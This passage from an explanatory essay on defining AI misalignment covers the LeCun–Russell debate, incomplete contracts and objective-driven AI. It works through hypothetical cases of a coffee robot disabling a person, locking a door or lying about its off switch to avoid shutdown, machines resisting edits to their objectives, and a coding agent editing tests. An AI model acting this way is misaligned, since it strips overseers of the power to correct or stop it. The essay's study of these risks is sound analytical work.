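| Click-maximising feed | No | No for operators, yes for disappointed readers | No | None, since operators wanted clicks | Yes |
| Flattering chatbot | Yes, if it seeks approval rather than to help | Yes for developers | Yes, if the praise does harm | Wrongly specified | Yes, if many people rely on it |
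| Model that helps a fraudster | No for the fraudster, yes for developers | No for the fraudster, yes for developers | Mainly misuse | Perhaps wrongly learned | Yes |
| Weak translator | No | Yes | No, a mistake | None | Only if such errors are widespread |
| Coding agent that edits the tests | Yes, unless it misunderstood the task | Yes | Yes, if it knew and did harm | Probably wrongly specified | Not clearly |

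Definitions of misalignment disagree about the news feed and the scam email because people want different things from the same system. The feed does exactly what its operators want but fails its readers, while the model that writes the scam does what its user wants and its developers don't. Studying the program more closely doesn't make either case clearer, because the answer depends on whose wishes we decide should count.

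Readers' clicks on the rubbish in the news feed don't necessarily mean they want it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it or acting on their real values, and reports an emerging consensus that choices alone are a poor guide for alignment. The operators could reply that they never promised to improve anyone. That would be a reason to call the feed aligned with its operators but bad for its readers, which is more informative than calling it just "aligned" or "misaligned".

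The definitions also differ on the weak translator, this time because of how they treat failures of ability. Christiano and DeepMind's researchers exclude these failures, but a purely behavioural definition includes them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes an even broader usage, "task reliability", in which a system is misaligned to the extent that it falls short of the best possible performance, so a pocket calculator that rounds its answers is slightly misaligned.

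The flattering chatbot is less controversial, at least judged by its developers' wishes. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats flattery as a relatively benign kind of specification gaming, but warns that a model that learns it may go on to tamper with its own reward. The coding agent comes closest to a clear case, because it was given a task and did something that looked like success, but the program still doesn't work. The main doubt is whether it understood the task, which its developers could investigate by telling it not to touch the tests and running it again.

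*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that progress by one definition of alignment can be a step backwards by another. For example, a model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but somebody who fears an AI takeover might worry that a better-informed model would also be better at deceiving its overseers. The paper grants that some work, such as removing harmful material from training data, is progress by every definition. It leaves the size of the conflict to future experiments, so we don't yet know how often these aims compete in practice.

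### Vague edges and fixed definitions

Many useful words are vague at the edges but still have clear cases. Doctors can't say exactly where good health ends, and a man with a slightly stiff knee may or may not be healthy, but a man with pneumonia clearly isn't. Misalignment has clear cases too. The coding agent is one, and a takeover by a machine that nobody wanted in charge would be a much clearer one.

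This reply answers the claim that the word is meaningless. It is less helpful for deciding borderline cases, just as the pneumonia example doesn't help the man with the stiff knee. Großmann's worry about a catch-all also remains. When a system does harm, people can nearly always say afterwards that they didn't intend it, and then every harmful outcome looks like misalignment.

He illustrates this with an AI system that invents the transformer in 2000. Everyone involved would probably have been delighted. If transformers later did great damage, the system would count as misaligned under a definition based on consequences, perhaps decades after it had done its job. Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence cases, where a court should ask what a person could have known at the time. He recommends choosing the target before looking at the result.

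Researchers can do that for each measurement. Before testing a coding agent, for example, they might write down that it is allowed to change the program's files but not the tests. Any change to the tests then counts as a violation, whatever the agent was trying to do and whether the change did harm or not. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests a similar approach for military AI, which might pass if extensive testing found no violation of certain constraints.

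A fixed definition makes a measurement clear but narrow. An agent that doesn't tamper with its tests might still delete a customer's records, and a military system might follow every written rule but misbehave in a situation the rules don't cover. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* concedes that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment. Researchers can therefore say that an agent passed a particular test, but they need more evidence to call it aligned in general.

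### Why vague terms still cause trouble

In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The share of American adults with the condition rose from about 32% to 46%, though nobody's blood pressure had changed. Both thresholds were clear, but comparing a count that used one with a count that used the other would be misleading.

Counts of AI misalignment have the same problem, and they also lack clear thresholds. Four of the five hard cases are misalignment if we count all behaviour that the designers didn't intend, but only two are if we require the harm to be done knowingly and classify the scam email as misuse. One organisation could therefore report twice as many incidents as another from the same five events. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, including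 car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of private data. The total is useful evidence that AI can do harm, but it doesn't show how many of the systems were misaligned.

Regulators face a similar difficulty. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that the Act's audit provisions don't distinguish between the different meanings of alignment. An auditor might check a model for bias against women and pass it, when the regulator wanted to know whether it could copy itself to other computers.

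Vague terms can also make a bad argument look good. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines an argument for catastrophic risk with two premises: people will soon deploy many kinds of misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would probably pursue certain values far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. The first premise is easy to accept if an agent is misaligned whenever its goals differ at all from those its designers wanted. But the flattering chatbot is misaligned in that sense, and it is unlikely to disempower anyone. The second premise is plausible only under a much stronger definition of misalignment, and under that definition the first is no longer easy to accept.

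Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If "misalignment" means only machines seizing power, there has never been a case of it, but that doesn't show that today's systems do what their developers intend or that the coding agent is nothing to worry about.

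## LeCun's claim that misaligned objectives are an old problem of law and institutions

LeCun regards misalignment as a familiar problem. In the 2019 Facebook thread, he wrote that people have been correcting misaligned values for millennia, by teaching children how to behave and by making laws for adults. A man who would like to take his neighbour's bicycle leaves it alone because he doesn't want to go to prison, so "don't steal" becomes one of his goals even if he never cared about it for its own sake. The wish to be liked has a similar effect. LeCun wrote that societies even manage this with corporations and governments, which are more powerful and intelligent than any one person.

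He also expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can edit their objectives directly. He concluded that the problems Russell described have "nothing to do with AI per se" and belong to law, economics, policy and ethics.

LeCun is right about the history, but an old problem can still be unsolved. He himself added that correcting companies and governments "occasionally fails", and he called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. If law works worst on powerful and intelligent organisations, it is a worrying model for controlling powerful and intelligent machines. His optimism therefore depends mostly on the claim that machines will be easier to correct than organisations.

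### Facebook's clicks

LeCun's example was Facebook, his employer at the time. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion in about 2017. It also acted against clickbait and favoured posts that friends had shared. He thought it unremarkable that the company had changed the objective after bad side effects appeared.

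Russell replied that this supported his own argument. LeCun had said that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a super-powerful machine a dangerous objective. Facebook's platform wasn't especially clever but was very powerful because it reached billions of people, and capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective. By LeCun's own account they did so twice, since the company abandoned both clicks and time spent as objectives.

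The example supports Russell's claim that competent people sometimes choose bad objectives, and LeCun's claim that they can replace them. But Facebook had the advantages that the software ran on its own servers and couldn't resist the change, and that anyone could see the clickbait. Russell added that the feed presumably still maximised some fixed objective, inside a corporation that maximised profit, so "we cannot switch it off". That overstates the problem, because Facebook could switch the feed off and a government could force it to. Still, a company will be slow to give up a profitable objective, even if the code is easy to edit.

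It also matters whose objective was wrong. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of a system's operator, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone the system affects. In one example, Mark maximises engagement on a social network, finds that this increases political polarisation, and continues anyway. In another, Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he removes race from its data. The program's decisions are still biased because it infers race from names and addresses.

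LeCun's view that the problem belongs to law and policy is much more convincing for Mark's kind of failure than for Ted's. A law could change Mark's behaviour by penalising polarisation, but it would do less for Ted, who already wanted the right thing and didn't know how to get it.

### Externalities and gaps in the law

Russell said that economists were already making his point when they talked about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. He described externalities as things that are missing from an objective and get damaged when a system maximises it. Suppose a factory earns £100 on each tonne of paint and does £150 of damage to a river where other people fish. The damage doesn't appear in the owner's accounts, so she keeps making paint. If the government charges her £150 a tonne, the damage does appear in her accounts, and she will stop or find a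 cleaner method.

He thought this could work for air pollution, which is fairly easy to measure, unless the polluter is too powerful. A news feed's effect on what its readers want is much harder to measure, so nobody knows what to charge. He suggested designing AI systems to leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them.

But externalities and misalignment are not quite the same. A household robot that breaks its owner's vase harms the person it works for, who already has good reason to want a careful robot. A fine might encourage the manufacturer to look for a solution, but its engineers would still have to find one.

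Russell's largest example was climate change. LeCun had written that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that many people consider climate change an existential or near-existential threat, and nobody designed it. He said that fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades earlier and outwitted the rest of humanity with a campaign to keep burning carbon. The example is a good reply to LeCun's remark about design. It also supports LeCun's view that the problem is older than AI, but it makes the problem look much harder than he suggested.

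Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed points everyone might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train machines in small matters, as parents train children. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building an unmodifiable machine powerful enough to threaten humanity.

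Bengio accepted this but worried about power. Companies can obey the law and still act against the common good, because no law covers everything. For example, England began taxing houses by their number of windows in 1696, as a rough measure of wealth, and owners bricked windows up to reduce their tax. Parliament didn't repeal the tax until 1851. Bengio argued that smarter agents find such gaps more easily and that more powerful ones do more damage by exploiting them. A weak person with bad values does limited, local harm, but a very powerful company or AI system could threaten a whole society and leave little time to react.

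He proposed fining companies that harm the common good even when they break no explicit law, and stopping any person, company or AI from becoming too powerful. These are legal and economic remedies, so he partly agreed with LeCun about where solutions should come from.

### Principals, agents and incomplete contracts

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent whose goals differ from hers and whom she can't watch all the time. A restaurant owner who pays her cook by the hour can't tell from the dining room whether he is working hard. Economists study which mixture of pay, penalties and monitoring will bring the agent's interests closest to the principal's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes alignment as a form of this "age-old challenge", much as LeCun does, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats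 the two problems as closely related.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explore the comparison in detail in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Ideally, a principal would write a complete contract, setting the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. In practice, people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't enforce a clause about something nobody can observe. Even a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. Presumably neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane destroys his crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

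Designers of AI systems leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. They don't think of everything, extra work is expensive, and they don't know how to measure or teach some of the things they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". So bad objectives are an old problem, as LeCun says, but people don't have to be stupid to create them.

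Stronger incentives can make the gaps more harmful. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Mechanics paid for each repair may recommend repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, a self-driving car with a large reward for speed might stop making room for other drivers.

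Designers choose a machine's goals, whereas an employee arrives with his own, and this difference seems to favour LeCun. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a machine gets the reward function its designers wrote, which may not be the one they meant. Once training begins, any difference between the two functions creates a conflict of interest like the one between the owner and her cook. Korinek and Balwit add that people can also "reprogram" one another, as parents do when they instil values in their children, and that programmers often have to work around software they can't easily change.

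### A missing clause about a vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper. A man hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and pays her for each box. Their contract doesn't mention vases because there was no vase in the room when they made it. If one later appears in her path, she walks around it. She knows he could charge her for breaking it, she could lose work or her good name, and she would feel guilty. Law and custom in effect add a clause to the contract, and both of them could rely on this when they made it.

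Now suppose a robot does the job. Its designers give it one point per box and subtract 0.01 points per second so that it works quickly. It has 50 boxes to carry, and each trip takes 20 seconds through the vase or 22 seconds around it.

- Through the vase: 50 − 0.01 × 50 × 20 = 40 points.
- Around the vase: 50 − 0.01 × 50 × 22 = 39 points.

The robot earns 40 points if it breaks the vase and 39 if it goes around, so it breaks the vase. If its designers subtract 10 points for a broken vase, breaking it earns only 30, and the robot goes around. But the penalty covers only vases, so the robot would still break a laptop in its path to gain one point.

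A general penalty for disturbing things would sometimes be wrong too. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out what a community would condemn, as the worker does. According to *Governing AI Agents*, the law already expects this of human agents, who must interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes training AI systems in legal rules and reasoning, which would require engineers as well as lawyers.

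The vase example is older than today's chatbots. A robot controlled by a current LLM would probably avoid the vase, because the model has learned from human writing that people don't want their things broken. LeCun could reasonably count this as the kind of progress he predicted. It is less clear whether such a system would learn an unfamiliar norm from the people around it.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a newcomer to a group of AI agents that discussed difficult exam questions. Each group had a pointless hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke it. Newcomers who followed the rule got more questions right. But newcomers given only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and their accuracy stayed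 below 30%.

Extra software for working out the rule helped, though unevenly. These newcomers also copied habits that had nothing to do with the rule, even when the researchers penalised them for it. Children copy pointless actions too, but less often when the action has a downside or another explanation. The rules were strange by design, so the experiment is better evidence about how LLMs learn an unfamiliar group's rules than about whether they follow ordinary ones, such as avoiding vases. It does suggest that LLMs don't yet learn norms as children do.

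A machine that knows a rule may still break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that LLM agents violate contracts when it is convenient, and suggests that real institutional incentives will be necessary. Such incentives are LeCun's remedy, but they are hard to apply to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law disciplines human agents by making them liable for misconduct. But *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that developers typically create an LLM agent for one task and then discard it, so there is no lasting agent to punish. A court could make the operator liable instead, but the operator would then need a reliable way to change the machine's behaviour.

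### How quickly people must correct an objective

LeCun and Russell agree that people will sometimes choose the wrong objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a mathematical model to ask when later corrections are enough. In their example, the designers of a content feed care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

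Resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no score can fall below zero.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score the feed maximises | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
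| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The feed's own score rises at every stage, but the total value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting point. The last stage adds about 0.1 to the feed's score and lowers the total by almost 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if the system keeps optimising the same incomplete objective and the neglected scores can fall far enough. Their proof assumes that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Real systems also don't optimise forever, so the theorem identifies a dangerous tendency but doesn't predict what a particular system will do.

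People can avoid the loss by stopping the feed at the early stage or by changing its objective. In the model, regular corrections guarantee improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and people put whatever currently matters most into each new objective. They must also correct it often enough:

speed of change × time between corrections < distance over which the current objective is a good guide.

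The system must not interfere with the corrections either. Facebook could correct its feed because it controlled the software, whereas in Russell's account the fossil-fuel companies fought the people who wanted to correct them. LeCun is right if future AI, like the feed, does not interfere with corrections, but a faster system would still need faster corrections.

### Where machines differ from people and companies

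Every copy of an AI model has the same faults, so thousands of copies can make the same mistake on the same day, while a dishonest employee usually has some honest colleagues. But a developer that fixes the model can replace every copy on its own servers at once, whereas no parent can correct a whole generation of children at once. The fix won't reach copies that other people have downloaded.

Detection is also easier in some ways. Developers can record everything a program does and put it through thousands of staged situations, which the police can't do to a suspect. But developers may not understand what they record. *Governing AI Agents* points out that human agents have a legal duty to tell their principals relevant facts they know, while how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question.

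Companies and governments also depend on people. Workers can strike, resign or talk to a journalist, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. This limits what powerful organisations can do even when the law fails. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the limit may weaken as AI takes over the work, because institutions could then function without people and drift away from human interests. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

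*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume unhindered technological progress, which is very unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on people being willing and able to hinder that progress. LeCun's comparison with law also assumes that people will keep enough power to enforce the rules.

### Whether engineers can edit a machine's objective

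LeCun wrote that machines will be easier to control than people because "we can physically modify their firmware", the software built into a device. A thermostat's owner can change its target directly, from 20 degrees to 18, but an LLM has no such setting for its goals. Engineers can edit the training objective, but training then adjusts billions of numbers, with results they can't fully predict. The video-game agent that ran past the coin learned the wrong goal even though its reward had no error to correct.

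LeCun's own account of AI in the thread creates a difficulty for his argument. He wrote that developers train nearly all AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carry out their tasks without using it. He meant this to be reassuring, because such a system can't spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. But if a trained network doesn't use its training objective, editing that objective won't change what the network does until engineers train it again. They then have to test the new version, because they can't reliably read its goals from its parameters.

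Training is still a very powerful form of teaching. Engineers can repeat a lesson millions of times, and if it goes badly, they can restore an earlier version of the model and start again. Machines may therefore be easier to correct than people, as LeCun expects, even if nobody can simply rewrite their goals.

Unlike LLMs, the machines LeCun wants to build would consult an objective whenever they chose an action, so an edit to it could take effect at once. But he wrote in 2019 that the objective would need a trainable part, so that people could teach the machine good behaviour without programming it. Engineers would then have to find out what that part had learned, as they do with an LLM. They could edit the rest at will, but only by writing down what they wanted, and they would be as likely as anyone else to leave out something important.

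## LeCun's claim that machines will lack dangerous drives and can be given safeguards

People can tolerate a badly written objective for a while if the machine lets them correct it. LeCun expects machines to allow this because he thinks they won't seek power or survival unless somebody builds in those drives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do".

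LeCun offered orangutans as evidence in the 2019 thread. They are clever but mostly solitary, and he said they don't try to dominate one another. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves do, which he attributed to their evolution in social hierarchies. He has also compared future machines to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than the politician but mostly don't want the politician's job.

These examples suggest that an intelligent creature needn't care about rank, but they don't show that it will be harmless. Palm-oil companies have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest because they wanted the land, without any wish to dominate orangutans. LeCun's account of evolution also leaves open whether machines could come to protect themselves for some other reason, just as aeroplanes can fly even though they didn't evolve as birds did.

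### The coffee robot

Russell thinks the other reason is the goal itself. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* quotes an interview in which he said that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". The robot therefore has a reason to keep running, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

In the thread, Russell described this as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables her. He said the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that she would interfere.

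Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, the person has a probability p = 0.01 of switching the robot off first, and the robot loses c points in time and effort if it disables her.

- If it leaves her alone, it expects 1 − p = 0.99 points.
- If it disables her, it expects 1 − c points.

The robot scores higher on average by disabling her whenever the penalty for doing so, c, is less than the chance that she shuts it down, p. If p is 0.01, the robot leaves her alone when the penalty is 0.05 points, but disables her when the penalty is 0.001, for an average gain of 0.009 points. In Russell's version, disabling the button carries no penalty, so the robot does better by disabling it if there is any chance of a shutdown. The calculation includes no term for fear, anger or ambition.

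Zador granted that this was a solution but thought it an odd one, like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. In his view, people think of killing first because they often resort to it, although it isn't especially common in nature or effective in the long run.

LeCun argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. In this example he is partly right, since the robot's reason to disable the person is worth only a hundredth of a point. But if she is already walking towards the switch, p is close to 1 and the robot could lose nearly all the coffee's value. An instrumental goal can be as strong as the goal it serves. Many people who dislike their jobs still go to work because they need the money.

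### Retaliation, penalties and a locked door

Zador also pointed out that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Suppose the robot loses 0.001 points for disabling the person, and other people then have a 30% chance of stopping it before it delivers. Its expected score from disabling her falls from 0.999 to 0.699, so it leaves her alone.

LeCun's remedy is a safeguard term, a part of the objective function that penalises harmful behaviour. If the robot loses 10 points for harming a person, disabling her gives it a score of −9.001, so it again leaves her alone.

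Now suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach it. Locking the door lowers the robot's score by 0.002 points, nobody retaliates, and the penalty for harming people doesn't apply.

| What the robot does | No safeguard | 30% chance of retaliation | 10-point penalty for harming a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the person | 0.999 | 0.699 | −9.001 |
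| Locks the kitchen door | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

With either protection in place, the robot locks the door. Zador had suggested something similar, saying that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and wouldn't need to kill anyone. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Engineers could add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot might then hide the switch or tell people it was broken.

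Another weakness of retaliation is that it deters only a robot that people can defeat. With these numbers, the robot again prefers attacking her to leaving her alone once the chance of successful retaliation drops below 0.9%. LeCun's penalty works no matter how strong the robot is, as long as its designers have described the harm correctly and the robot can recognise it.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, wrote in the thread that designers would naturally give such a robot priorities that put a life above coffee. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

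Russell would rather make the robot uncertain about what people want. For example, it might assign a 60% chance to a person wanting coffee and a 40% chance to her not wanting it. Bringing coffee earns 1 point if she wants it and loses 1 point if she doesn't. If the robot brings the coffee regardless, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it leaves the switch alone and she turns it off only when she doesn't want coffee, its expected score is 0.6 points. This gives the robot a reason to leave her in control, even if its designers never thought of the door.

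Bengio liked this approach. But the robot loses its reason to defer if it becomes certain that it knows what she wants, and it has less reason if she often presses the switch by mistake. Engineers would also have to build a robot that learns about people's wishes in roughly the right way.

### LeCun's five answers

When Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, LeCun gave five reasons for thinking that people could cope:

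1. The robot's motive to survive ends with its task.
2. Designers will include safeguard terms.
3. They can add more terms later.
4. Machines are physically vulnerable.
5. Specialised machines can defend people against rogue ones.

LeCun wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and "You can turn it off." That is true in Russell's model, because the robot has no reward left to gain, but it disables the person before it delivers the coffee. Some tasks also have no natural end. Olds gave the example of an AI that aims to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would always lose something by being shut down. LeCun's point is a good argument for giving machines short tasks, but a company may want an agent that runs its warehouse all year.

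LeCun thought only "unbelievably stupid" people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records a similar argument from 2023, when he said it was very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not to design good objectives for them. But these are different skills. Facebook's engineers were very capable and still chose the wrong objectives. Engineers can test a machine's capability by setting it hard problems, while a gap in its objective may stay hidden until the machine meets a situation nobody thought of.

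LeCun would deal with unforeseen behaviour by adding new terms to the objective. But the coffee robot's arithmetic also applies to that change. If the new term would lead the robot to deliver less coffee, it scores better under its present objective by preventing the change. This is one way a machine could end up with the "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives that LeCun mentioned in the thread. The arithmetic doesn't prove that real machines would resist such changes, and designers could penalise resistance if they could define it.

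LeCun wrote that even a superintelligent machine has a certain size and certain needs, so people could attack it. He added that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This argument is reassuring about a household robot, but less so about software that can copy itself. The virus example also fits his argument awkwardly, because people have never eradicated influenza despite being far more intelligent than the virus.

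LeCun was most confident about defender machines, saying that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would win every time given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule isn't reliable. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, beat Stockfish, a program people had spent years refining for chess alone. AlphaZero did, however, run on more powerful hardware. A defender must also detect the attack and have a good objective of its own. Bengio took Russell to be worried that defenders would carry weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other machines.

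Besides the biased discriminators, Bengio cited actor-critic learning as a reason to doubt LeCun's idea that one AI system could set another's objective. In this method, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how well they will turn out. Critics tend to be biased too, so in the standard version engineers don't use the critic's prediction as the actor's objective. If the critic predicts 5 points and the actor then scores 7, training makes the action more likely because the result was better than predicted. The actual score corrects for the critic's mistakes. A machine that judges whether another machine has behaved well has no such score unless people supply one.

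### Whether 99.9% is safe enough

Bengio wondered whether the two sides simply differed in how much risk they would accept. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell was not. Neither LeCun nor Zador adopted that figure.

Even a 99.9% chance of safety can be too low. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 99.9% chance of landing safely, about 100 would crash every day. A 0.1% chance of human extinction amounts to about eight million deaths on average, not counting future generations.

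The risk also grows with the number of people who take it. If 100 developers each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Real developers copy one another's methods and precautions, so their risks wouldn't be independent. But the calculation helps explain why Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. LeCun's answers about safeguards describe what a competent designer would do, so they are less helpful if the danger comes from the least careful designer.

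### How many goals favour staying switched on

Alex Turner, whose thesis on side effects appeared three years after the debate, thought both sides should instead have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy in a particular environment, given their beliefs about which objectives a machine might have. Russell had found one objective in one small model for which disabling a person was optimal, while Zador thought that killing everyone would almost never be optimal. Neither estimated the probability of the broader class of behaviour that worries people, such as avoiding shutdown.

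Turner and his colleagues later proved that, in many environments, most objectives make it optimal for a machine to keep power, which Turner defines as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. As a simple example, suppose a machine can end up in any of four situations, and it is switched off in one and running in the other three. If we know nothing about its goal, each situation is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so staying on is the better choice for three-quarters of possible goals. If 99 situations require it to stay on and one doesn't, the share is 99%.

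But developers choose objectives deliberately, and an engineer who rewards a machine for shutting down on request has chosen one of the exceptions. Turner grants LeCun and Zador this point, since there is no obvious reason why the objective people choose has to reward power. The original theorems also describe agents that act optimally, whereas trained agents are imperfect in many ways. A later paper extended the results to other ways of making decisions, but they can't be used to predict which goals a particular training run will produce.

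Zador might still be right that very few goals favour killing everyone, since locking people out is usually enough to stop them interfering. Turner's results count more strongly against the idea that a machine is safe unless someone gives it a desire for power.

### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun has since proposed a design that he thinks would make the safeguards reliable. He set it out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gives a simpler version. The system would be safe because of the way it chooses actions, whereas developers make an LLM safer by fine-tuning, or further training. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the main parts, which work in this order:

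1. A perception module uses cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. A world model predicts the state of the world after each action.
4. A cost module scores those predictions.
5. The actor revises its plan to make the cost as low as possible, carries out the first action, and the process starts again.

In the 2024 version, the cost has two main parts:

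total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the predicted states.

The task cost measures how far the machine would end up from its goal. The guardrail costs are LeCun's safeguard terms, and they apply throughout the plan, so the machine can't ignore a danger along the way even if the plan ends well. Long plans have several levels, each with guardrails. In LeCun's example, a system going from his New York office to Paris plans to reach the airport, which requires taking a taxi, which in turn requires going down to the street.

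Suppose a robot carrying hot coffee can take a 20-second route past a child or a 30-second route around her. The robot is penalized 1 point per second and 1,000 points for scalding the child. If its world model predicts a 10% chance that she will run into the robot, the short route has an average penalty of 20 + 100 = 120 points, compared with 30 for the long route, so the robot goes around her. If the model predicts a 0.5% chance, the short route's average penalty is 25 points, so the robot goes past her.

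LeCun's design also allows a system to plan for the worst case. The short route then has a cost of 1,020 at either probability, so the robot always goes around. But a robot that assumed the worst everywhere might never carry hot coffee. Both methods depend on good predictions. If the world model doesn't recognise the child or wrongly rules out a collision, even a perfectly written guardrail won't protect her.

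LeCun says that such a system "must" obey its guardrails, but if a guardrail is only a penalty, a larger penalty can outweigh it. If the robot lost 2,000 points for late coffee and 1,000 for scalding a child, it would scald the child to avoid being late. An absolute rule could instead exclude every plan that might hurt her, however large the penalty for late coffee. Since no plan is free of risk, engineers would still have to decide how much risk the rule allows.

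LeCun has also changed his emphasis on editing objectives. In 2019 he insisted that people must be able to update them. The 2022 paper rules out changing the most basic costs, either through learning or by external modification, and his 2024 slides call the guardrails "immutable". Slides by LeCun (2022) combine these fixed costs with trainable ones, which predict the fixed costs and can be configured for a task. Fixing the basic costs would stop a machine from gradually unlearning its safeguards, but it would also preserve any mistake in them. Perhaps he means that engineers could replace the fixed part between versions, but they would then need the old version to let them do it.

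### Machines with hunger and curiosity

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studied the part of LeCun's design that contains the fixed costs. He argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the costs LeCun suggests could make a machine harder to control.

LeCun's 2022 paper compares these costs to pain, hunger and other basic drives in animals. A robot might have a high cost when its battery is low or something presses too hard on its body. Curiosity could lead it to explore, and praise or the joy of people nearby could lower its cost. LeCun had earlier told the BBC that robots wouldn't have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. A low-battery cost is ordinary engineering, and a robot vacuum that returns to its dock to recharge isn't generally seen as a threat.

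Byrnes worries that a much more capable machine could reason about what might keep it from recharging. If people might refuse to plug it in, it would have an incentive to flatter them, or to find a power supply that doesn't depend on them. A curious machine would gain from exploring without permission. Removing pain, hunger and curiosity wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine trying to design a better solar cell would also benefit from more power and fewer interruptions. A machine without curiosity might also not learn well.

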